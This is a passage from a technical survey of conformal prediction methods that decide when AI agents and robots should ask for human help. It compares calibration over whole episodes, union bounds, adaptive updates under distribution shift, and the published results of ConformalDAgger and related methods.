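| HotpotQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 7.1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| MMLU, Llama-2-7B | 7.9 | 22.3 | 17.0 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 10.8 | 12.1 | 16.1 |

Si and colleagues summarize the saving as up to 30%, though it is well over half for MMLU with Llama-2-7B. Coverage was close to 90% or above throughout, so most of the difference reflects how the network used its calls. But the sets held between 2.1 and 3.2 answers on average, and the table doesn't include the user's effort in choosing among them. A penalty on set size helped in one case, MMLU with Llama-2-7B, where it reduced the average set from 2.14 answers to 1.48 and increased the number of calls by less than 2%.

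Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, put limits on success and on calls for help instead of using prediction sets. Their agent runs a 7-billion-parameter model on a local device and can pass a step to a larger model in the cloud. A probe monitors the local model's internal state and stops its reasoning once the intended action has settled. If the perplexity of that action is above a threshold, the cloud model chooses the action instead, as in the ReDAct agent of Piatrashyn and colleagues.

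The designer sets a minimum success rate and a maximum share of steps passed to the cloud, here 70%. Calibration works like the risk control that Liu and colleagues used, except that it tests pairs of thresholds against both limits and picks the passing pair that leads to the least reasoning. If some pair passes, both limits hold at once with a probability of at least 90%. If none passes, the local model works alone, which stays within the limit on cloud steps but may miss the minimum success rate.

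On three of the four tasks, the agent used 43–65% fewer reasoning tokens than an agent that used full reasoning and a calibrated threshold for help. The effect on calls for help varied. The table shows results for two of the tasks.

| Task | Agent | Success | Passed to the cloud | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (MBPP) | Local model alone | 71.9% | 0% | 1,183 |
| | Full reasoning, calibrated help | 77.9% | 78.6% | 1,206 |
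| | Short reasoning, calibrated help | 71.4% | 34.6% | 422 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Local model alone | 85.2% | 0% | 173 |
| | Full reasoning, calibrated help | 86.4% | 8.2% | 173 |
| | Short reasoning, calibrated help | 89.0% | 25.5% | 18 |

On the arithmetic problems, the agent did 90% less reasoning but asked for help three times as often, because a model that stops early is less sure of its answer. Farzaneh and Simeone count this as a benefit because they find that long reasoning makes the local model overconfident in wrong answers. The trade makes sense when local computing is scarcer than help.

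The programming results show that even a guarantee about the success rate can lead to unnecessary calls for help. The required success rate was 69%, and the local model with full reasoning reached 71.9% without any help. In one calibration set it solved 119 of 154 problems, or 77%, and still failed the test. Because there were 45 threshold pairs to check, each had to meet a very strict standard of evidence, and 119 solved problems were too few, though 123 were enough. The agent with full reasoning and calibrated help then sent nearly four-fifths of problems to the cloud. Its calibration had no limit on calls, so the comparison with the new method is uneven.

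All of these agents ask when they are uncertain, but a question is worth asking only if the answer would change the result. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) bases the trigger on the probability that help would materially improve the agent's own output. It minimizes how often the agent asks, while limiting how often the agent acts alone when help would have made a material improvement. The best policy is to ask whenever the probability of such an improvement exceeds a threshold. A designer can define material improvement to exclude fixing a misplaced mug, so that the robot has no reason to ask about it.

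An agent that acts alone doesn't find out whether help would have mattered, so the method also has the agent request help in a small random share of the cases where it expects no benefit. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics, the method led to substantially fewer requests than when the model decided for itself, and useful help was missed about as often or less often. But the limit on missed help counts every case equally once the improvement is large enough to matter, so a designer who worries more about wrong deletions than lesser errors would still have to weight them separately.

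## How much caution comes from guaranteeing a whole episode

Task length is another explanation for over-caution. Covering every step of an episode, as KnowNo's multi-step version does, takes a looser cut-off than covering a single step, so more wrong options enter the prediction sets. A longer episode also has more steps at which the trigger can fire.

### What a ten-step guarantee requires

Joint coverage is the share of episodes in which the prediction sets contain the right action at every step. Suppose a user wants 85% joint coverage over ten steps. If misses at different steps are independent, each step needs about 98.4% coverage, because 0.984¹⁰ ≈ 0.85. With only 85% coverage at each step, joint coverage would be about 20%.

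A designer who doesn't know how misses at different steps depend on one another can use the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances of a miss at each step. Splitting the 15% error level equally over ten steps allows 1.5% per step, so each step needs 98.5% coverage. If the steps were independent, about 98.4% would be enough, so the union bound adds only a tenth of a percentage point. Nearly all the added caution comes from requiring coverage for the whole episode rather than for each step separately.

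That caution can lead to many more requests for help. Suppose the scores of right answers and of the strongest wrong answers follow normal distributions of equal width, and a right answer scores better than a wrong one in 90% of random pairs. A cut-off that keeps 85% of right answers then keeps 22% of the strongest wrong ones. Raising coverage to 98.4% for the joint guarantee keeps 63% of them, which almost triples the number of steps at which a wrong option stays in the set. The union bound raises coverage to 98.5%, which keeps 64%.

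The bound is much looser when misses cluster in a few bad episodes. The table shows the coverage each step needs for 85% joint coverage over ten steps.

| How the misses fall | Coverage needed at each step |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same episode | 98.5% |
| Independently | 98.4% |
| Five in every failed episode | 92.5% |
| All ten in every failed episode | 85.0% |

The union bound requires 98.5% in all four cases. Calibrating on one number per episode avoids this excess caution, because that number already reflects how the misses cluster. KnowNo calibrates on the lowest confidence in each task, so its needless questions don't come from the union bound. *PASC* (2026) does the same for chains of language-model stages, using the highest nonconformity score in the chain.

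The union bound also needs more data than calibrating on whole episodes. With an error level of 1.5% per step, the threshold is infinite if there are fewer than 66 calibration episodes, and a 50-step task needs at least 333. Calibrating on whole episodes at an error level of 15% needs at least six, regardless of their length.

### More steps, more interruptions

False alarms also accumulate. If a trigger has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, it interrupts 92% of 50-step episodes that needed no help. To interrupt only 10% of them, the trigger would need a false alarm rate of about 0.2% per step.

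KnowNo's sorting trials fit this pattern, though some of the questions were useful. If each step had an independent 58% chance of prompting a question, 93% of the three-step trials would have included at least one. The observed share was 92%.

Dropping the joint guarantee would not solve this problem. In the ten-step example, a cut-off with only 85% coverage per step still keeps a wrong option at 22% of steps, so about 92% of episodes would contain at least one such step. Clustering would again reduce the number of episodes affected. In the 50-step task, false alarms at 5% of steps would interrupt only 25% of episodes if they came ten at a time.

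A score that works well on single decisions can be far too weak to keep both misses and interruptions low over a long episode. For 85% joint coverage over 50 independent steps, with false alarms in no more than 10% of episodes, the right answer must outscore the wrong one in all but about 1 pair in 25,000 under the bell-curve model.

### How motion planners dealt with long horizons

Joint coverage caused excess caution in robots that move among people before it did in language-model planners. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) used a neural network to predict where pedestrians would be at each of the next T time steps. They drew a circle around each predicted position, and the robot planned a path that avoided the circles. This method has no help trigger, so excess caution takes the form of large circles, which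 force detours or leave no path at all.

They calibrated each moment separately and divided the error level by T, the number of moments, as the union bound requires. In one simulation with 20 moments, a 95% target and 2,000 calibration trajectories, each circle's radius was therefore the 1,996th smallest calibration error, whereas a single prediction would need only the 1,901st. The circles contained the pedestrians throughout 498 of 500 test trajectories, or 99.6%.

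In a second simulation, a car crossed a busy junction in 60 planning steps. Lindemann and colleagues considered their 1,500 calibration trajectories too few to divide the error level by 60, so they divided it by 30. By the usual formula, dividing by 60 would have set every radius at the largest error in the calibration set. Even with the smaller divisor, the car broke its safety constraint in only one of 100 runs, where the target allowed five. They name the union bound as a possible source of the excess caution.

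Some of the caution came from predicting too far ahead. In the first simulation, a robot that made new predictions at every step had an average cost about 11% lower than one that fixed its whole path at the start. In the second simulation, no path fixed at the start satisfied the constraints.

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, replaced the union bound with a single score for each trajectory:

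R = max(α₁R₁, …, α_T R_T).

Here R_t is the prediction error at moment t and α_t is a weight. Ordinary conformal prediction on R gives a threshold C, and the circle at moment t has radius C/α_t. As with KnowNo's single cut-off, the chosen coverage rate applies to all the circles jointly.

The weights matter because errors grow with time. With equal weights, the maximum would usually come from the last moment, and the first circle would be as large as the last. Cleaveland and colleagues set aside some of the calibration trajectories to find weights that add up to one and make C as small as possible. In one run with pedestrians, the weights fell from 0.211 at the first moment to 0.012 at the twentieth, so the last circle was about 18 times as wide as the first.

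With a 95% target, Cleaveland and colleagues' method covered 95.6% of pedestrian trajectories, compared with 99.5% for the union bound. For the altitude of a simulated F16 jet, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%. Their method produced significantly smaller regions in both cases, and the relative improvement was greater for pedestrians. They attribute this difference to the pedestrian errors, which had a longer tail of extreme values. The union bound sets its thresholds far out in that tail.

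The misses in the jet's results also appear to have clustered strongly. The union bound allowed a miss rate of 0.2% at each of 25 moments, or 0.05 misses per trajectory in total. Only 0.7% of trajectories contained any miss, so those that did must have averaged about seven.

*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024), a later paper on planning, similarly rescales the errors at all time steps into one score, and it also obtains tighter regions than Lindemann and colleagues did. A help trigger could weight its steps in the same way. If the last steps of a task are usually the hardest, a single cut-off for all steps is looser than the early steps need.

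### Whether an agent's mistakes cluster

A pedestrian who is a metre from the predicted position now will probably be about as far off a moment later. An agent's successive decisions may be less closely linked, and there is less evidence about them.

Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, measured the link in a two-step system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of any attack. If the steps have miss rates p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance of at least one miss is

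p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ − ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Across six language models and two datasets, the correlation averaged 0.30, though it was close to zero on one dataset. With a 90% target and the error level split equally, joint coverage averaged 92.7%. By the formula, a correlation of 0.30 would let the designer lower the coverage of each step only slightly, from 95% to 94%.

The correlation seems to come from inputs that are hard at both steps, since it remained when a different language model handled each step. Li also shows how a system's design can create a spurious correlation. If the broad category chosen at the first step determines which labels are available at the second, an error at the first step always causes an error at the second, and the measured correlation is close to 1.

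For longer chains, pairwise correlations are not enough to correct the union bound. Li constructs two three-step systems in which every step fails half the time and every pair of steps has the same correlation, 0.08. One system has at least one failure in 73% of runs and the other in 96%. All these figures are rates of missing the right answer. Li doesn't measure how often the system would pass a case to a person, and warns against confusing the two rates.

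In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied longer episodes in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. With both language models they tested, an agent was more likely to succeed at a step if all its earlier steps had succeeded. Multiplying the steps' success rates therefore underestimated the agent's reliability beyond the first few steps. In chains of linked questions, they found this dependence in only one of four conditions, and only barely. The waste in a union bound probably varies a good deal from task to task.

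### When calibrating each step is not enough

The opposite mistake is to calibrate single steps and assume that the whole episode is then safe. Lin and colleagues use a two-step agent to show why this fails. Its success depends on one toss of a fair coin. In one version, both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. In another, the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. Each step succeeds half the time in both versions, so an agent that always reports 0.5 confidence is perfectly calibrated at each step. Multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25, but the true chance that both steps succeed is 0.5 in the first version and zero in the second.

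A trigger based on that product would be too cautious in the first version and not nearly cautious enough in the second. The example uses confidences, but the same reasoning applies to prediction sets, because their coverage at each step doesn't determine their joint coverage.

It also depends on what counts as success at a step. Lin and colleagues point out that the second version stops being a counterexample if a step counts as successful only when the task can still be completed afterwards. The first step then always fails, because it either goes wrong or makes the second step's failure certain, so a confidence of 0.5 is no longer calibrated. This definition is hard to use, since an agent would have to know whether any route to success remains.

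The product formulas assume that no later step can repair a failure. Many agents can retry a command or turn back, so they can complete the task without getting every step right. For these agents, some of the caution from joint coverage is unnecessary even if the calibration is exact.

Feliren and colleagues, whose ENCP method guides agents through buildings, compared calibration on whole episodes with ordinary conformal prediction, which treated each step of each calibration route as a separate example. They tested three navigation policies, DUET, HAMT and Recurrent VLN-BERT, on R2R, a collection of route instructions. They also tested DUET and HAMT on REVERIE, where the agent has to find a described object. The table gives results for a 90% target, with one minus the model's confidence as the basic score.

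| Policy and dataset | Ordinary: steps covered | Ordinary: actions per set | ENCP: steps covered | ENCP: actions per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET, R2R | 85.4% | 2.6 | 96.5% | 6.7 |
| HAMT, R2R | 88.3% | 2.4 | 94.3% | 3.8 |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT (PREVALENT), R2R | 87.3% | 2.7 | 97.2% | 4.5 |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT (OSCAR), R2R | 88.6% | 3.1 | 97.1% | 4.5 |
| DUET, REVERIE | 87.1% | 5.3 | 97.5% | 8.8 |
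| HAMT, REVERIE | 92.9% | 4.3 | 99.0% | 5.3 |

Ordinary calibration missed the target in five of the six cases. Feliren and colleagues attribute this to the dependence between steps, and also note that the threshold collapses when a policy puts nearly all its probability on one action. With a 70% target, DUET's sets on R2R averaged one action and covered only 61% of steps.

The change of buildings probably explains much of this shortfall. The calibration routes ran through buildings that the policies had seen in training, while the test routes ran through new ones. If the routes had been exchangeable and numerous, ordinary calibration should have come close to the target coverage for an average step, even if the steps within each route were dependent. It still would not have guaranteed joint coverage of all the steps in a route.

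ENCP exceeded the single-step coverage target because it aims at the stricter goal of covering every step of a route. In new buildings, it missed that goal for five of the six combinations of policy and dataset. Those sets were therefore larger than the single-step target required but too small to meet the target for whole routes.

ENCP also adjusts its sets for confidence by dividing each score by two minus the model's top confidence. With a calibrated threshold of 0.5 and a top confidence of 0.95, it keeps actions with a confidence of at least 0.475, so only the top action can stay. If the top confidence is 0.4, it keeps every action with a confidence of at least 0.2.

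This adjustment may itself enlarge the sets. With HAMT on R2R, ordinary calibration at a 90% target and ENCP at an 80% target both covered about 88% of steps, but ENCP's sets averaged 3.1 actions, compared with 2.4 for ordinary calibration. Feliren and colleagues also trained a small network to choose the adjustment, which made the sets even larger without consistently improving coverage.

In a test of such sets as a help trigger on R2R, DUET asked for the right action whenever its set exceeded a chosen size, and the simulator supplied the answer.

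| When the agent asks | Ask rate | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 actions in the set | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 actions | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 action | 68.7% | 98.8% |

Replacing a limit of eight actions with the single-option rule more than doubled the ask rate and raised success by under eight points. Most of the benefit came from asking at the steps with the largest sets, so a designer who can tolerate some failures could avoid about half of the questions. A higher error level could also improve success at a similar ask rate, because it leaves more steps with a single option.

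The simulated helper knew the whole map and never made a mistake, and the researchers compared the size limits on the same routes they used for testing, so a real deployment would probably do worse. The coverage guarantee also doesn't extend to these assisted runs, because help changes what the agent sees next.

### Dividing the error level unequally

The union bound holds for any division of the error level among the steps, as long as the shares add up to no more than the total. A designer can therefore allow more misses at the steps where a strict cut-off causes the most questions.

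This example uses the bell-curve model again, with ten steps and a total error level of 15%. The right answer outscores the strongest wrong one in 90% of pairs at the one hard step and in 99.9% of pairs at each of the nine easy steps. If every step gets an equal 1.5% share of the error level, wrong options stay in the set at an average of 0.77 steps per episode. Giving 9.6% to the hard step and 0.6% to each easy step reduces that average to 0.59, with the same guarantee.

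*Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models that look up documents over several turns before answering. Its method, MiCP, determines when the model has enough information to stop. At each turn, the model produces 15 sample answers, and MiCP groups them by meaning. If the answers agree closely enough, the model stops. Each turn has its own agreement threshold, set from calibration questions whose right answer has not yet appeared among the samples.

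The share of such questions on which the model may stop anyway at turn t is α_t. The shares have to satisfy

Σ u_t × α_t ≤ u × α,

where u_t is the share of questions still open at turn t that the model can't yet answer, u is the share whose right answer never appears at any turn, and α is the overall error level. A generous allowance is therefore expensive at a turn where many questions remain unanswerable. MiCP tries many divisions on a separate set of 300 questions and picks the one with the best balance between few turns and correct stopping.

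The model then returns every answer that was frequent enough in the samples. If it has used all its turns, it can also include "can't answer". The guarantee is that the set contains the right answer if that answer appeared in the samples at any turn, and "can't answer" if it never appeared. A set can therefore count as correct without helping the user.

Zhou and colleagues tested MiCP on six question sets, two of them versions of the same collection, with a limit of three turns per question. Coverage was at or above the target in nearly all cases. Averaged over the six sets, MiCP saved 18% of turns with Qwen3.5-9B, 13% with GPT-4o-mini and 8% with Gemma-2-9B. The largest saving was with Qwen3.5-9B on questions built from templates, where MiCP used 1.78 turns on average instead of 3. It was easier to tell which of these questions the model could answer. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions,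 which consists of real search queries, MiCP saved no turns.

Stopping early usually made the answer sets smaller too, since later turns often added wrong answers. But with GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, stopping early increased the average set from 2.7 answers to 3.5. This saved turns but would have meant more work for a person choosing among the answers.

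## What happens when the agent's own actions change the data

Calibrating on whole episodes handles dependence between steps, but it still assumes that new episodes come from the same distribution as the calibration episodes. An agent can break this assumption just by acting, because its actions and the help it receives determine what it sees next. Experiments have found that this can make a trigger either too cautious or too bold.

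### How an agent leaves its calibration data behind

Suppose a designer calibrates a trigger on recordings of a robot arm working alone. In use, the trigger fires at step six. A person takes over, then hands back the arm with the gripper at an angle that appears in none of the recordings. From step seven on, the confidence scores come from situations that are missing from the calibration set. If the robot later trains on the person's corrections, its behaviour changes again.

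KnowNo avoids part of this problem because its calibration runs contain only correct actions, and a person who picks the correct option keeps the robot on the same kind of run. It loses that protection if the person's help takes the robot off that kind of run or if the model changes. Lin and colleagues list conformal guarantees for whole agent runs as an open problem in the field.

A fixed cut-off can then make the agent ask for help unnecessarily or make a mistake without asking. Suppose the cut-off is 0.25, and in familiar situations the model gives the right action a confidence of 0.80 and no other action more than 0.10. Only the right action reaches the cut-off, so the agent takes it. In an unfamiliar situation, the confidences might flatten to 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. Two actions now reach the cut-off, so the agent asks for help, and it keeps asking for as long as the confidences stay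 this flat, even if its first choice is right every time. The model might also give 0.90 to a wrong action, in which case only that action reaches the cut-off and the agent takes it without asking.

Lin and colleagues found confident mistakes of this kind in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. The first mistake came about a third of the way through the episode with one language model and a fifth with another. At that step, both models stated a confidence above 0.84 in the action. The agent later recovered in about six out of ten of these episodes, but fewer than one in ten of them succeeded, because recovering had used up too many of the permitted steps. A trigger based on stated confidence would probably not have asked for help when it would have been most useful.

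Different kinds of confidence can also drift in different directions within one run. In all four setups that Lin and colleagues tested, the agents were too confident late in their runs that the whole task would succeed. In ALFWorld, their confidence in single actions drifted the opposite way. A fixed threshold on task confidence would tend to make an agent ask for help too rarely towards the end, while one on action confidence would tend to make it ask too often.

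*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) finds that when language models see one another's answers, peer pressure can shift a model's scores even if the question stays the same. As a result, a calibrated rule for deciding when to act or escalate can let a model act on wrong answers.

### Too cautious with two vehicles, too bold with three

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) measures both failures in one simulator, where vehicles must cross a circle without colliding. Each vehicle predicts where the others will go, and conformal prediction sets how much extra distance it keeps from their predicted paths. Excess caution again leads to detours and deadlocks. Because the vehicles react to one another, a vehicle that keeps more distance changes the others' paths, which also changes the prediction errors that were used to set the distance.

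The simplest approach is to calibrate once, on 1,000 recorded runs. Binny and Dixit's alternative splits the same number of runs over four rounds. Each later round calibrates on new runs, recorded while the vehicles drive with the distances from the previous round. A second version also retrains the predictor in each round.

| Vehicles and target | Calibration | Predictions that missed | Runs with a collision | Runs that succeeded |
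|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, 15% | Once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two, 15% | Repeated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two, 15% | Repeated, with retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three, 10% | Once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three, 10% | Repeated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three, 10% | Repeated, with retraining | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, calibrating once made the vehicle far too cautious, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three, the miss rate was four times the target. It's hard to tell why the results went in opposite directions, because only one vehicle kept a calibrated distance in the two-vehicle test, while all three did in the other. The 0.3% miss rate in the two-vehicle test also exaggerates the effect of the shift. Binny and Dixit calibrate on the largest error in each run but count misses over individual predictions, which would make the miss rate low even without a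 shift.

In the first test, repeated calibration kept the vehicle closer to its planned path. In the second, the vehicles strayed further from their paths with repeated calibration alone than with a single calibration, but stayed closer when retraining was added. Binny and Dixit prove that the calibrated distance settles if each change in it causes a smaller change in the next round's distance. For example, if an extra metre changes the next distance by half a metre, the gap to the stable distance halves each round. If an extra metre changes the next distance by more than a metre, the distance may never settle. In the three-vehicle test without retraining, the distances began to change again when the researchers ran more rounds.

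A help trigger could create a similar loop. A lower cut-off makes the agent ask for help more often, the help leads to new situations, and the scores from those situations change the cut-off at the next calibration. Even if the loop eventually settles, the theorem does not guarantee coverage for the rounds before then.

### Correcting the error level after every step

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct for shift while the system runs. Their method replaces the fixed error level ε with a working level α, which it changes after each step:

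α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (ε − miss(t)).

Here miss(t) is 1 if the prediction set lacked the right answer and 0 otherwise. Lekeufack and colleagues' controller uses the same update but replaces miss(t) with a general loss.

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 0.045 and a covered step raises it by 0.005, so one miss takes nine covered steps to undo. If the level starts at 0.1 and the agent misses three times in a row, the level falls to 0.055, then 0.01, then −0.035. A level of zero or below allows no misses, so the set includes every option and the agent has to ask for help. The level becomes positive again only after eight covered steps. In a 15-step robot run, three misses at the start would therefore make the robot ask for help on more than half of the steps, even if its difficulty had passed by the fourth step.

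The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps, the working level has moved by γ times the sum of all the differences between ε and the misses. It can't move far, because below zero the sets hold everything and misses stop, and above one the sets are empty and every step is a miss. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which gives

|share of misses − ε| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

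In the example, the right-hand side is 19/T. After 1,000 steps, the miss rate must be within 1.9 percentage points of 10%, regardless of the data and how the agent's actions affected them. Like the bound for Lekeufack and colleagues' controller, this bound does not constrain the miss rate over a run of only 15 steps.

A smaller γ makes the sets steadier but weakens the bound. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments. At that value, it would take 23 misses in a row to push the level from 0.1 to below zero, but the bound becomes 181/T, or about 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps.

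Even a tight long-run coverage guarantee doesn't limit how often the agent asks for help. Suppose an agent's prediction sets repeatedly contain every option for nine steps and then a single wrong option at the tenth. Coverage is exactly 90%, but the agent asks for help at 90% of steps and is wrong every time it acts alone. Gibbs and Candès show that coverage at a typical step is close to the target if the data shift slowly and the method has been running for a while, but an intervention that puts a robot in an unfamiliar position causes an abrupt shift.

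### Learning the answer only by asking

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock volatility and county vote counts, where the true value always becomes known later. An agent that acts without asking for help may never find out what the right action was. It learns the answer when it asks, so its feedback comes mainly from steps where it was already unsure.

If an agent gets feedback only when it asks for help, the updates to its prediction sets can be biased. Suppose its sets miss the right action at 20% of the steps where one option remains and it acts alone, and at 2% of the steps where several remain and it asks for help. It observes only the 2% miss rate, which is well below a 10% target, so the update shrinks its sets and it acts alone more often.

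*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that most methods for adversarial data streams assume feedback at every step. It studies weaker feedback, which reveals the right answer only if the prediction set contains it. This resembles a person picking from a list, but the agent would still need such feedback on the steps where it acted alone.

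### ConformalDAgger and the expert who changes course

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2025) presents a help trigger for feedback that arrives only some of the time. The robot first trains on an expert's demonstrations, then works while the expert corrects some of its actions, and then retrains on the corrections. This scheme is called DAgger, and the paper's version is ConformalDAgger.

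The robot outputs continuous motion, so its prediction set is an interval around the planned action, and a miss means that the expert's action falls outside it. A rule called intermittent quantile tracking adjusts the interval's half-width q whenever the expert gives feedback:

q(t+1) = q(t) + (γ / p(t)) × (miss(t) − ε),

where p(t) is the probability of getting feedback at that step. Without feedback, q stays the same. Dividing by p makes rare feedback count for more. If the expert responds at one step in five, each response moves the interval five times as far, so the average movement matches that of a robot with constant feedback.

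The rule needs some chance of feedback at every step, even when the robot is confident. With a constant γ and errors no larger than B, the gap between the miss rate and ε is bounded by (B/γ + 1/p)/T, where p is the smallest chance of feedback at any step. This bound grows without limit as p approaches zero. It makes sense only as an average over when feedback arrives, since the robot can't correct itself in a run with no feedback. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee concerns the long run, while real robot runs are finite.

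The division by p can itself cause excess caution. Zhao and colleagues also tested the rule on Amazon's share price, with feedback at 10% of steps, a 90% coverage target and their fastest update setting. A version that cancelled the division covered 90% of prices. Keeping the division raised coverage to 94% but made the average interval nine times as wide.

ConformalDAgger asks for help when the interval grows wider than a threshold. The researchers chose this threshold by hand so that the robot asked occasionally before anything changed. At half that threshold, the simulated robot asked for help at 70–80% of steps from the first episode. The guarantee covers only how often the interval contains the expert's action, so a designer still has to decide how wide the interval must be before the robot asks.

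In the main simulation, a robot carried a cup to the place where the expert wanted it. The robot worked for 15 rounds, with retraining after each, and the expert stepped in unprompted at a random 20% of steps. From the fifth round on, the expert wanted the cup somewhere else. Zhao and colleagues compared ConformalDAgger with three earlier methods. EnsembleDAgger asks for help when several copies of the policy disagree and a classifier predicts that the robot's action will differ from the expert's. SafeDAgger uses only such a classifier. LazyDAgger does the same, but keeps the expert in control until the robot's action is close to the expert's again.

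Before the expert's behaviour changed, the expert intervened at about 20% of steps. This was about the rate of unprompted help, so the robot asked for almost none. In the fifth round, interventions rose to about 60% of steps with ConformalDAgger and about 30% with EnsembleDAgger. If the robot's requests were independent of the expert's unprompted help, the robot asked for help at about 50% and 13% of steps, respectively. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 0.4 and settled at 0.2, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 1.0 and settled at 0.4. After retraining, the robot's behaviour was closer to the expert's new behaviour with ConformalDAgger than with EnsembleDAgger.

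Tripling the intervention rate sped up learning, because the robot was wrong about what the expert wanted and each answer became training data. Counting only interruptions would make the increase look like over-caution. But LazyDAgger asked for more help than ConformalDAgger and learned no faster. When the expert's goal stayed the same, all four methods remained near the 20% rate of unprompted help, with LazyDAgger slightly above it.

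In the hardware trial, a robot arm used a sponge to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard. It had learned from 50 demonstrations of a straight wipe, and the expert then switched to a zigzag. Over 25 attempts, ConformalDAgger's requests for help added up to about 35 time steps of human control, far more than when the expert kept wiping straight. EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger asked only slightly more after the switch. LazyDAgger showed a similar pattern to ConformalDAgger but did not ask in every attempt. The researchers judged by eye that, after retraining, the robot using ConformalDAgger made a more distinct zigzag than the robots using EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger.

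These trials are good evidence that a conformal trigger can respond usefully to change, but in the main trials the change came from the expert. When the simulated robot started in an unfamiliar position, which is closer to what an agent's own actions might cause, ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger did only marginally better than the other two methods. A robot that never retrains would also gain much less from the extra questions, because it would need the same help again next time.

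### Questions at random

Zhao and colleagues' robot received unprompted help, which gave it feedback on steps where it would not have asked. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a system without such help. At each step, the system can either output a prediction set or ask for the right answer. If it outputs a set, it never receives feedback on whether the set contained the right answer.

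To solve this, the system asks at random. Over T steps, it asks at each step with probability T^(−1/3), which is 10% for 1,000 steps and 1% for a million. Each answer shows how every candidate threshold would have done at that step. The system keeps a running score for each threshold, again giving rare feedback more weight, and favours thresholds that produce small sets containing the right answer. With six candidate thresholds, expected coverage can fall short of the chosen level by up to 37 percentage points over 1,000 steps and 3.7 over a million, so this guarantee is also useful only over long runs.

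In one test, a classifier sorted prompts to a language model into a safe class and 13 kinds of risk. It had been trained on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 59% on prompts that people might write to evade it. Skalse and colleagues' method requested the correct label for about 5% of prompts. Adaptive conformal inference, which received the correct label for every prompt, produced smaller prediction sets at similar coverage, but the difference was surprisingly small.

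Many random questions would be counted as needless interventions, since they come when the system is right. But they are needed to find the mistakes it makes confidently. Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing when to ask based on past steps and the current input can't improve the worst-case guarantee. But they assume the data stream is fixed in advance, which excludes an agent whose actions change what comes next.

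### Guarantees that allow for the agent's own changes

Adding a margin can preserve a guarantee after the agent's policy changes. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) assumes a limit on how strongly other agents react to a change in the robot's policy. It multiplies that limit by the size of the policy change and adds the result to the safety distance. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses similar limits for teams of robots. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) instead divides the possible situations into regions and allows for how much prediction errors can vary within each.

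For a help trigger, the equivalent would be lowering the confidence cut-off. If a policy update could reduce the agent's confidence in a right action by at most 0.10, a cut-off of 0.25 would have to drop to 0.15. The agent would then ask for help more often after every update, even if its confidence had not fallen.

*Conformal Policy Control* avoids a worst-case margin by using the probabilities of each action under the agent's old and new policies, which the agent knows. It estimates the new policy's risk by reweighting data from the old one, which is known to be safe. Suppose the old policy acts alone half the time and asks for help the other half, and acting alone causes harm in 4% of cases. Its risk is then 2%. If the new policy acts alone 90% of the time, each past solo action gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the new policy's estimated risk is 3.6%.

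If the user tolerates only 3%, the method holds the new policy closer to the old one. It caps each action's probability at β times its old probability and rescales the results to add up to one:

π_β(a) ∝ min(π_new(a), β × π_old(a)).

With β = 0.6, the capped values are 0.3 for acting alone and 0.1 for asking. After rescaling, the agent acts alone 75% of the time, and its risk is 3%. The full method also accounts for limited data. It starts from the most cautious β and raises it until the estimated risk would exceed the limit.

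This guarantee applies to the policy that the method selects. Earlier conformal methods for such feedback loops could guarantee coverage only for a policy fixed beforehand, so designers lost the guarantee if they used the prediction sets to choose the policy. The new guarantee holds on average across situations and includes an allowance for how much β depends on any single example. In a test on designing molecule-like sequences, the share of unusable designs rose above 80% without the method, and a moderate limit on that share slightly improved the best designs. None of the experiments involved asking for help.

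The method also assumes that the mix of situations stays the same, which fits separate questions better than the steps of a robot run. A designer could treat a whole run as one action, but the weights of its steps would then multiply, and a weight of 1.8 per step becomes about 6,700 over 15 steps. A few calibration runs would dominate the estimate, so the method would probably have to keep the agent close to its old, more cautious policy.

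## Whether calibration limits missed failures or false alarms

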